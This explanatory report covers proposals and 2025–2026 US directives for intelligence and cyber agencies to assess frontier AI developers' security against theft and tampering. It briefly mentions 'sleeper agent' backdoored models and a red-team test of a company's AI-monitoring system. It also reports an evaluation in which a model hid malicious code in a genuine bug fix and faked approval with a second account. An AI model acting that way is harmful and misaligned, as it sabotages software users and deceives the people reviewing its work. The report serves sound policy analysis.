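# Proposals for National Intelligence and Cybersecurity Agencies to Assess the Security of Frontier AI Developers

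## What it means for a government agency to assess an AI developer's security

A security assessment of a frontier AI developer is a check of how well the company protects its models, research, networks and premises against attackers. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to copy or corrupt these companies' trained models and research. Researchers, officials and some of the companies have therefore proposed that government agencies advise on, test or certify the companies' defences. The White House has also issued its own directions, including Executive Order 14409.

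### What there is to steal

The obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. Those prices are old, but the gap between them explains the appeal of theft. A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Many safeguards are built into the weights or into layers closely tied to them (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026), so anyone who has the weights could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

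Some of the most valuable models are never released to the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, treats such models as China's main target. The Chinese military could use a stolen model directly. China could also use it to speed up AI research or to pass its abilities on to smaller, cheaper models (distillation), and so get around US export controls on chips. The incentive to attack developers grows as they hand more of their research to AI. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a frontier model's value then comes increasingly from research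 inside the company and less from paying customers, and a rival state gains by taking the model or by denying it to others.

Training methods are harder to protect than either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. Publicly known incidents have also involved this kind of know-how. The Cipher Brief article mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details, and a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

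Tampering is a separate danger. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that look harmless in testing and misbehave later. An intruder who could alter training data or code might plant similar behavior in a model intended for use in a power grid or an army. The developer would still have its weights and might not notice the change.

### The five security levels

The usual scale, from the same 2024 study, has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get access to model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and asked the experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry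 out the attack it blocks. Each level includes the requirements of those below it, and the testing is more demanding at higher levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Testing in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Mandatory outside reviews; rewards for people who report flaws |
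| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Continuous penetration testing, buildings included; an elite outside red team with access to designs and code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Deliberate attempts to get weights out; testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A constant search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

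SL5 is a large step up from SL4. The SL5 Standard compares the attacker at that level to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since called in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach it.

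An agency could not simply adopt the scale as a pass mark. Its designers wrote that it was neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. There was least agreement about what a company should do at the levels where a state agency would have most to contribute.

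### What developers claim to meet

Anthropic's current protections, which it calls ASL-3, are meant to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Its February 2026 Risk Report places two groups out of scope: state attackers with capabilities such as novel attack chains, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders broadly, as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. Since SL3 covers disgruntled employees, ASL-3 appears to fall short of SL3 on insiders. Until May 2025, the insider exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, according to the policy history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026).

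Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry once models can substitute for scarce weapons experts or automate top-level research, but the company declines to commit to that level on its own. Its August 2026 Risk Report stated that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the standard for defending against sophisticated insiders and state attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

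Other accounts are less detailed. In a May 2025 document on its partnerships with governments, OpenAI described hardware-backed security, strong cryptography and "zero-trust" design, in which no user or device gets access by default. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives an outside estimate that most frontier developers are between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker added that nobody states this publicly.

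Outsiders have trouble checking a developer's security claims. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company probably does not meet even its own standard. That standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post argues must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report lists ten security controls but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Redacting the caveats is sensible because they would help an attacker, but it means that only people to whom the company gives inside access can judge how good the controls are.

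### Testing the company and testing the model

"Government testing of AI" can mean either a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, or a security assessment, which measures how well the developer protects the model. A model can perform alarmingly well in a capability evaluation whether its developer's network security is excellent or poor.

An evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in late July 2026 shows how testing a model differs from assessing its developer's security. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the normal safeguards. ai.rud.is reports that in ten runs, models took 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model registered accounts over the anonymising network Tor, hid malicious code inside a genuine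 bug fix for an open-source project, and used a second account to fake approval for the change. The British government learned a good deal about Mythos 5 from this, but nothing about whether an intruder could copy the model out of Anthropic's data centres.

In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal AI use. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has patched some of them. This exercise tested the company's defences, but only narrowly, because the system is meant to detect misbehaving AI, not foreign spies. A full security assessment would test networks, staff, suppliers and buildings in the same way.

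Capability evaluations are relevant to security assessments because more capable models are more worth stealing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company concluded in April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A government can use capability evaluations to decide which companies need a security assessment first, but not as a substitute for the assessment.

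### From advice to certification

Proposals use words such as "test", "review" and "audit" loosely, but these activities produce different results. Advice produces guidance that the company may ignore. The Cipher Brief article, for example, proposes that US agencies publish voluntary guidelines for securing unreleased models. An audit produces a list of gaps between a written standard and what the auditor finds in records, settings and interviews. It can establish that a control exists, such as a requirement that two employees approve access to weights, but not that the control would stop someone determined to get round it.

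Testing a developer's defences in practice requires someone to attack them. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and it produces a list of flaws that an intruder could use. A red team imitates a particular kind of attacker, usually without the defenders' knowledge, and reports how far it got and when, if ever, the defenders noticed. In a purple team, attackers and defenders work together openly and share findings throughout. This improves the company's alarms, often on the same day, but doesn't give a fair measure of how its staff would have responded without warning.

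Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that an organisation meets a stated standard. Customers, insurers or regulators can rely on the resulting status, and the certifying body can withdraw it. Certification usually rests on one or more of the other activities. For example, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) links third-party audits to an industry certificate, and independent government penetration tests to a regime that Congress would create.

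A clean result from any of these assessments does not prove that a developer is secure. A network test leaves most other routes of attack unexamined, and strong defences against hacking do not make up for weak ones against bribery or burglary, as the 2024 study stresses. A team that finds no weaknesses in three weeks also has not shown that a state would find none in three years.

### Which agencies, and why agencies at all

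In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government systems. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian cyber defence agency. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates hacking and espionage on US soil. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models by agreement with their developers.

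Britain has a similar split. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defending themselves, while AISI tests advanced models. In both countries, one body tests models and another knows the most about foreign hackers.

The main reason to have a government agency assess a developer's security is its knowledge of state attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A private tester who works from published cases will therefore underrate the threat. Intelligence agencies read the classified reports, and some also carry out such operations themselves. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 alone, according to press reports that RAND cites. Few commercial firms can imitate a foreign intelligence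 service as well as people who run these operations professionally.

An agency that holds a record of a developer's weaknesses becomes a target itself, and the study counts several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. An agency may also do less for an AI developer than it could, by withholding its best tools. Each use of a secret software flaw risks exposing it, and the flaw may be more useful in operations abroad than in a test of an American company.

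Any proposal for such an assessment therefore has to specify its legal authority, the staff it would need, and whether it is voluntary or mandatory. Breaking into a private network is normally a crime, so an agency needs the owner's consent or a statute that permits the test. People who can imitate a top state attacker are scarce, and their agencies already have other work for them. A company can refuse a voluntary test, or accept it and not fix the vulnerabilities it finds, while a mandatory test requires legislation and enforcement. Mitch and colleagues expect binding government standards to provide the most security but also to place the heaviest burden on companies.

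## What the White House has directed since 2025

The White House has dealt with the security of frontier developers in three documents. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, makes recommendations to federal agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026 and *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. None of the three requires a developer to let an agency check its defences. NSPM-11 comes closest, because it orders the NSA and other agencies to offer developers help with security, including joint red-team exercises.

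All three rely on the president's control over the executive branch. A president can direct how agencies use the powers Congress has given them, but a memorandum cannot give them a new right to enter a private company's network. Both June directives require agencies to act "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", so neither adds legal powers or money.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

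The recommendation most relevant to developers' security is a single bullet point under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". The White House asked the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI and intelligence agencies to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" to help companies protect their work from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The plan sets no deadline or method, so the agencies could have satisfied the request with an occasional briefing.

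Another recommendation concerned data centres for military and intelligence use. The plan said AI was likely to handle some of the government's most sensitive data, and called for these sites to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of SL5. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, were to write new technical standards with industry. An assessor could test sites against these standards, but they would apply only where the government runs models on its own secrets. A spy who wanted the weights could still target the developer's less protected servers.

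The plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Companies in banking, energy and other industries already use such centres to warn one another about attacks. DHS was to set up the new one with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive presented it as part of an effort to help critical infrastructure operators protect their AI systems, so a hospital or power company would probably gain more from it than a frontier developer.

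The 2026 directives returned to all these subjects, often with different agencies in charge.

| Subject | Agencies named in the 2025 plan | Related order in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting developers from spies and insiders | Defense Department, DHS, CAISI, intelligence agencies | NSPM-11: security partnerships, led by the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA |
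| High-security data centres | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | NSPM-11: a roadmap for high-security computing facilities and an AI test range |
| Sharing information about threats | DHS, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office | Executive Order 14409: a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury |
| Testing frontier models for national security risks | CAISI, with other expert agencies | Executive Order 14409: classified tests, with the NSA director deciding which models qualify |

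The NSA gained most from these changes. The 2025 plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models, whereas the 2026 order only requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. DHS kept a role in testing models, through CISA, but has no named role in the partnerships to secure developers. The FBI has no named role in those partnerships either, although Trump addressed NSPM-11 to its director, among other officials.

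The Treasury's clearinghouse overlaps with the proposed AI-ISAC but has a narrower job. It is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches, in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. AI developers would benefit, like any other company, when the clearinghouse found a flaw in software they used. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

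### Executive Order 14409

The order's statement of policy includes protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". In section 3, the order's main provision on frontier AI, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". This process evaluates what a model can do, but not how easily someone could steal it.

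The agencies first set a threshold of hacking ability. The NSA director then decides whether a model crosses it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their systems before it spreads more widely.

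No one examines the developer's network, staff or buildings during this process. Section 3 does mention cybersecurity and "insider-risk", but as conditions on the government's access to a model, which protect the developer's property while agencies handle it. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

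The rest of the order does not fill the gap. Section 2 strengthens the defences of military, intelligence and civilian government systems, and directs CISA to help state authorities and small infrastructure operators get better tools. Section 4 prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That might deter some criminals from attacking a developer, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service working from abroad.

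A covered-model designation could still be useful for security, since it would identify the models a hostile state would most want for cyber operations. The NSA could offer help to the developers of those models first. But the order does not tie NSA help to the designation, and developers of covered frontier models have no new duty to protect them.

The 30-day window is also hard to apply to models that companies use only internally. It runs up to a planned release to "other trusted partners", and a model used only for the developer's own research may have no such release date. A developer can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the order does not require it to. A model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 could remain outside the process for months.

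Section 3 ends with an assurance to industry that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This clause limits how agencies may read section 3, but does not prevent Congress, or a later order based on another law, from imposing a licence. It also concerns the development and release of models, so a law requiring security inspections of the companies themselves would not contradict it.

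The benchmarking process and the voluntary framework were both due by 1 August 2026. In its July briefing, the Congressional Research Service said they could fall short if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also said the order left unclear what resources the benchmarking would need and which organisations would do the technical work. Companies that took part could expect closer cooperation with security agencies and more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

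### NSPM-11 and "willing" companies

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum mainly about speeding up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Section 4(c), however, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to set up partnerships with "willing" companies for protecting the country's most advanced AI systems. This included protecting them against malicious distillation, which uses a model's answers and requires no access to its weights. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center.

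The agencies must offer partnerships, but companies may refuse them. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the memorandum "offers new partnerships with willing private-sector companies". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, also reads the effort as voluntary.

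The White House listed what a partnership "may include":

- sharing threat intelligence
- "joint AI red-team exercises"
- help with personnel vetting
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- improving the physical and cyber security of data centres
- technical support similar to what the government gives the defense industrial base

Together, these cover most of what a full security assessment would have to examine. Help with vetting could be especially valuable, because a private employer can check an applicant's references and criminal record but cannot search classified files for links to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's security standard excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers.

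The red-team exercises are harder to interpret. AI companies often use "red-teaming" to mean prompting a model to see whether it will do something dangerous, rather than imitating an intruder on a network. NSPM-11 defines terms such as "robustness" and "steerability" but not "red-team", so an agency could comply by attacking a model, a network or both. The word "joint" suggests an exercise in which attackers and defenders work together (a "purple team") more than an unannounced test.

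Section 4(c) also sets no standard for a company to meet, does not require the agency to write up its findings after an exercise, and leaves the company free to ignore them. Because the listed activities are optional, the agencies could choose the easiest ones. Sharing intelligence reports with a developer's security team would count as a partnership even if the government never tested the developer's network.

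Two other provisions could eventually supply a standard. Under section 5(e), the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA director were to write a strategy and guidance with "baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise". Section 5(f) called for standardised testing methods, including for "conformity verification" of high-security AI systems, which means checking that a system meets set requirements and is a basic part of certification. Both provisions concern AI that the government uses, but the Defense Department could write the resulting practices and tests into its contracts, applying them to any developer that wanted its business.

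The memorandum tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and orders work on a reserve of outside experts who could help the government. It does not specify how many people the partnerships would require or which existing agency tasks would have to wait. Without a new appropriation, the executive branch would have to take people off other work to test developers' networks.

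The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. Some cooperation was under way by early December, when the NSA announced that it was "collaborating with the labs" against foreign spies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The announcement does not show that the agencies had formed the partnerships by the deadline, or that any of them had begun joint exercises. Some details may be secret, because the memorandum provided for a classified annex.

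### CAISI's agreements and the Super Intelligence Force

The government had begun testing models by agreement before either June directive. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to get access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI is now responsible for this work. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing test results. Like the executive order, they concerned models and gave the government no role in checking the companies' networks.

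They did establish regular contact, which the administration then extended to the top of government. In late September or early October 2026, Trump hosted executives of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), said the industry would effectively police itself under the accord. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, also known as the Super Intelligence Task Force.

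Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. He oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also sit on it. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

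The task force coordinates federal policy on AI, and a security programme for developers would fit within that role. Its members include the official who oversees the NSA, a senior Pentagon technologist and the head of the Treasury, which leads the work under Executive Order 14409. The task force has concentrated on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. This avoids waiting for Congress but limits the task force to the powers its members' agencies already have. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a company that deceives customers about its security, but it has no staff trained to imitate a foreign intelligence service.

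### Pressure on companies to cooperate

A developer can formally decline everything the White House has offered, but its freedom is more limited in practice, starting with the designation of covered models. The NSA director can decide that a model has crossed the threshold without the developer's consent, but needs access to the model to test it, and the developer controls access to unreleased models. Designation imposes no duties under the order, so a company that objected to it would lose little by staying out of the framework.

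Government contracts give the administration more leverage. Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 directs the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that show "a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent with" the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement to end contracts also covers subcontractors, so it applies to developers that supply the government only through another company.

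The clause grew out of a dispute with Anthropic. Breaking Defense, a military news site, describes it as aimed at companies that try to limit what officials may do with their AI, which the administration accuses Anthropic of doing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says many observers saw the clause as a response to a legal battle involving the Pentagon. The dispute was about who controls a model after the government has bought access to it, not how well Anthropic guarded its weights.

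Section 3(b) does not clearly apply to a company that declines a joint red-team exercise. The policies the section refers to cover how the government buys and uses AI, and the offer of partnerships appears elsewhere, addressed to "willing" companies. But the phrase "pattern of conduct" is vague, and some of the officials who offer the partnerships also help decide whether to end a contract. A developer with large defence contracts might reasonably hesitate before refusing a partnership.

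The same clause could also obstruct security work. An agency that had cut its ties with a developer might still want to test the developer's systems or warn it about spies. NSPM-11 allows this through waivers of up to a year, for purposes that include "test and evaluation arrangements" and "threat intelligence sharing". Agency heads must report each waiver to the White House in writing within 30 days. Breaking Defense mentions reports that the NSA has such an exception. If a security programme depended on waivers, a political quarrel over the use of a model could end the government's help in protecting it.

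The administration has also gone beyond voluntary methods at least once. According to a single sentence in a Congressional Research Service briefing, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The briefing does not name the model or give the legal basis, but it suggests that Congress consider what the episode means for companies' compliance and for future policy. Developers might conclude that showing the government an unreleased model is risky.

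### The cryptography pause

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a December 2026 Axios report (VandeHei, 2026), described a much less voluntary relationship. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration had asked them to pause that work. He added that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", in what resembled "a secret regulatory regime".

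Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google's work nearly stopped in November. One of the two people said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei had been unsure whether every company complied.

The NSA was also considering future rules that could require government security clearances for people in the industry who did sensitive cryptography work, make companies limit what customers could do with cryptography, and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether the government intended these as formal requirements, how it would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread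 of American cryptography. Reuters compared the possible clearance rule with the government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which eventually failed.

The accounts of the pause agree on the main point and fit the companies' public behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that they were restricting customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about such research. VandeHei's claim that the administration rejected some models is less well supported, because the article names no model, date or legal authority. If it is accurate, the 30-day review has become close to preclearance, which section 3 of the executive order does not authorise.

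Security was part of the reason for the pause. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption, and the companies "secure and police themselves". The administration had no established way to check that the companies' defences were good enough, so it appears to have chosen to ask them to stop. A credible security assessment might have allowed some of the research to continue under guard. The proposed clearances would be a step in that direction, though they would make vetting a condition for doing the work, whereas NSPM-11 offers help with vetting to willing companies.

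The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December. "The NSA is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," it told Axios, as Lotz recorded. The agency said it was working with the companies so that their technology "stays secure and can be developed at full speed with confidence". The published passages of its statement do not mention cryptography, clearances or withdrawn models, and the agency did not immediately answer a request for further comment, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). If the agency meant AI development as a whole, its statement could be consistent with a pause in one sensitive field.

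In the same statement, the NSA acknowledged that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people". It presented itself as a partner in their defence, the role section 4(c) gave it. The passages made public do not name the companies involved or explain whether NSA staff test their networks or only brief their security teams.

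## The NSA's AI Security Center and Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center helps more than 1,300 private organisations defend themselves. Most of this work is for the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military. The AI Security Center, which NSPM-11 names as the NSA's channel to AI developers, is part of the Collaboration Center. A frontier developer that accepted the NSA's help would therefore join a system built for defence contractors.

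### The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

The NSA set up the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to give companies practical warnings drawn from foreign signals intelligence. The center grew from 10 partners to more than 100 in its first year, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. It passed 1,300 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the NSA's cybersecurity review for that year.

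The word "partner" covers two quite different relationships. In one, large contractors and technology providers exchange information with NSA analysts, which happened about 35,000 times during the year. The center helped one company discover that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, was targeting an American cybersecurity firm that sells software to the military. Tips from several companies also revealed that hackers were scanning contractors' networks for a known flaw, and the center warned other contractors before it could detect any break-in. AI developers could benefit from the same arrangement, since a spy who fails at one company may try another.

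Smaller suppliers mainly receive free protective services through an NSA programme. By 2024, 1,000 companies had enrolled, about 1 percent of the more than 100,000 in the defense industrial base. The programme's web page, *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, lists four services.

| Service | How it works | Main limit for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Protective DNS | Checks every internet domain that a company's computers look up against lists of malicious ones, and blocks the matches | A careful attacker can use a domain that nobody has flagged |
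| Attack surface management | Examines the company's internet-facing systems as an attacker would, and ranks the weaknesses | Does not reach the internal systems that hold model weights |
| Threat intelligence collaboration | Gives the company's analysts non-public intelligence over a secure channel, where they can also ask questions | Helps only if the NSA knows about the attacker and can share what it knows |
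| Continuous autonomous penetration testing | Lets a company run AI-driven attacks on its own internal network, as an outsider or a malicious insider, and repeat them after repairs | Designed for small businesses with no testing expertise |

NSA's *National Secure Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2023), a fact sheet, reports that protective DNS blocked a billion instances of malicious or suspicious activity. In a small pilot of the penetration-testing service, companies found more than 25,000 vulnerabilities in their internal networks and fixed thousands of the serious ones. These figures count blocked connections and software flaws, so they do not show how many break-ins the services prevented.

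A more useful figure comes from the center's work with over 20 suppliers to the US European Command. Its programme blocked more than 3.4 million threats to these suppliers, 3.2 million of them using warning signs that the NSA had provided. Commercial security products might have caught some of the same traffic, but the agency was clearly contributing information of its own.

None of the four services sends an NSA team to break into a company. The closest is the penetration-testing platform, which the company operates itself. The platform could contribute to the continuous testing that RAND expects at SL3, but it could not replace the elite outside red team that RAND also expects at that level, or the testers with intelligence experience at SL4.

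### Who qualifies and how a company enrols

To qualify for the center's services, a company needs either an active Defense Department contract, as a prime contractor or subcontractor, or access to the department's non-public information. The company emails the center, which confirms that it qualifies and arranges a call if there are questions. The company then signs a short form, which the NSA (2024) calls the "DIB Framework agreement" in an enrolment leaflet. Commercial providers help install the services, which takes under 30 minutes in some cases. A company can take all four services or only one.

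The Defense Department pays for the services because they protect its sensitive information on contractors' networks. Companies do not have to report security incidents to the center, although their defense contracts may require them to report them elsewhere. According to the 2023 fact sheet, non-disclosure agreements cover all the partnerships.

These terms make it easy for companies to join but give the NSA little leverage. The agency can send a company a ranked list of weaknesses, but the published terms don't oblige the company to fix them. That might reassure a developer worried about regulators, but an independent check on the developer would require a different arrangement.

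### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023. An NSA study had identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to a news report quoted in *NSA AI Security Center* (Schneier, 2023). The center brought together the agency's existing work on AI security. Nakasone said it would "help industry understand the threats against their intellectual property" (The Washington Times, 2023).

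The center's formal mission is narrower. It promotes the secure development and use of AI in national security systems (the government's intelligence, military and classified systems) and in the defense industrial base. Its 2024 objectives were to counter foreign threats to AI systems that the government might want to use, build partnerships with AI vendors and users in national security, and promote good security practices. The first objective could cover a frontier developer that has not yet sold anything to the military, but it would less clearly cover one whose models the government had no interest in using.

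The AI Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Its web page (NSA, *Super Intelligence Security Center*) still places it inside the Collaboration Center and lists protection against theft as part of its job.

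In 2024, Tahira Mammen led the AI Security Center and Kristina Walter led the Collaboration Center. David Luber was above them as head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate. By September 2026, David Imbordino headed the directorate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The 2024 review gives no headcount or budget for the AI Security Center. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models, and says tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters complex. But most of them have other jobs, and testing a model requires different skills from breaking into the company that built it.

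### The center's guidance

The center's most visible product is written advice. Its first information sheet, "Deploying AI Systems Securely", appeared in April 2024. The NSA wrote it for defence companies and national security system owners that run AI systems built by someone else. A frontier developer is usually the supplier of such systems.

Later publications dealt more directly with developers' own work. "AI Data Security" (May 2025) covers the data used to train and operate AI systems, as HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* reported. In March 2026 the NSA published guidance on the AI supply chain, which it divides into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. TechInformed reported that the guidance is for organisations that develop AI as well as those that buy or deploy it.

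Two more sheets followed in the spring of 2026. The NSA (2026) joined Australia's cyber agency and others in advising on agentic AI, meaning systems that act with little supervision. In May, the AI Security Center published a sheet on the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting AI systems to other services. A developer's security team could use both sheets, but neither is mainly about protecting unreleased weights from foreign states. A bill in Congress would have the AI Security Center write a playbook on protecting advanced AI from theft.

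In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the guidance most clearly addressed to frontier developers. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity, preserving evidence, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the isolated environments where developers test models.

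That document focuses mainly on the danger of an AI agent exceeding its instructions. Its definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an adversary told the agent to take, so it would not cover a spy hijacking an agent to copy weights. Better monitoring might still catch the spy, but a developer could follow all ten practices and remain vulnerable to a bribed employee or a compromised supplier.

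### Whether a frontier developer qualifies

A developer meets the published eligibility test for the free services if it has an active Defense Department contract or supplies the department through another company, such as a cloud provider. Sales to civilian agencies do not count, even though those agencies may also handle sensitive data.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a contract can be a fragile basis for security help. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to cut off the company and told its vendors to do the same, according to Free Press Journal's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. If fully enforced, those instructions would have closed both contract routes to the services. A federal judge later temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials were planning a new contract covering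 Anthropic's technology and that the White House wanted to use the contract as a model for other companies. An active contract with any part of the Defense Department, including the NSA, should satisfy the test.

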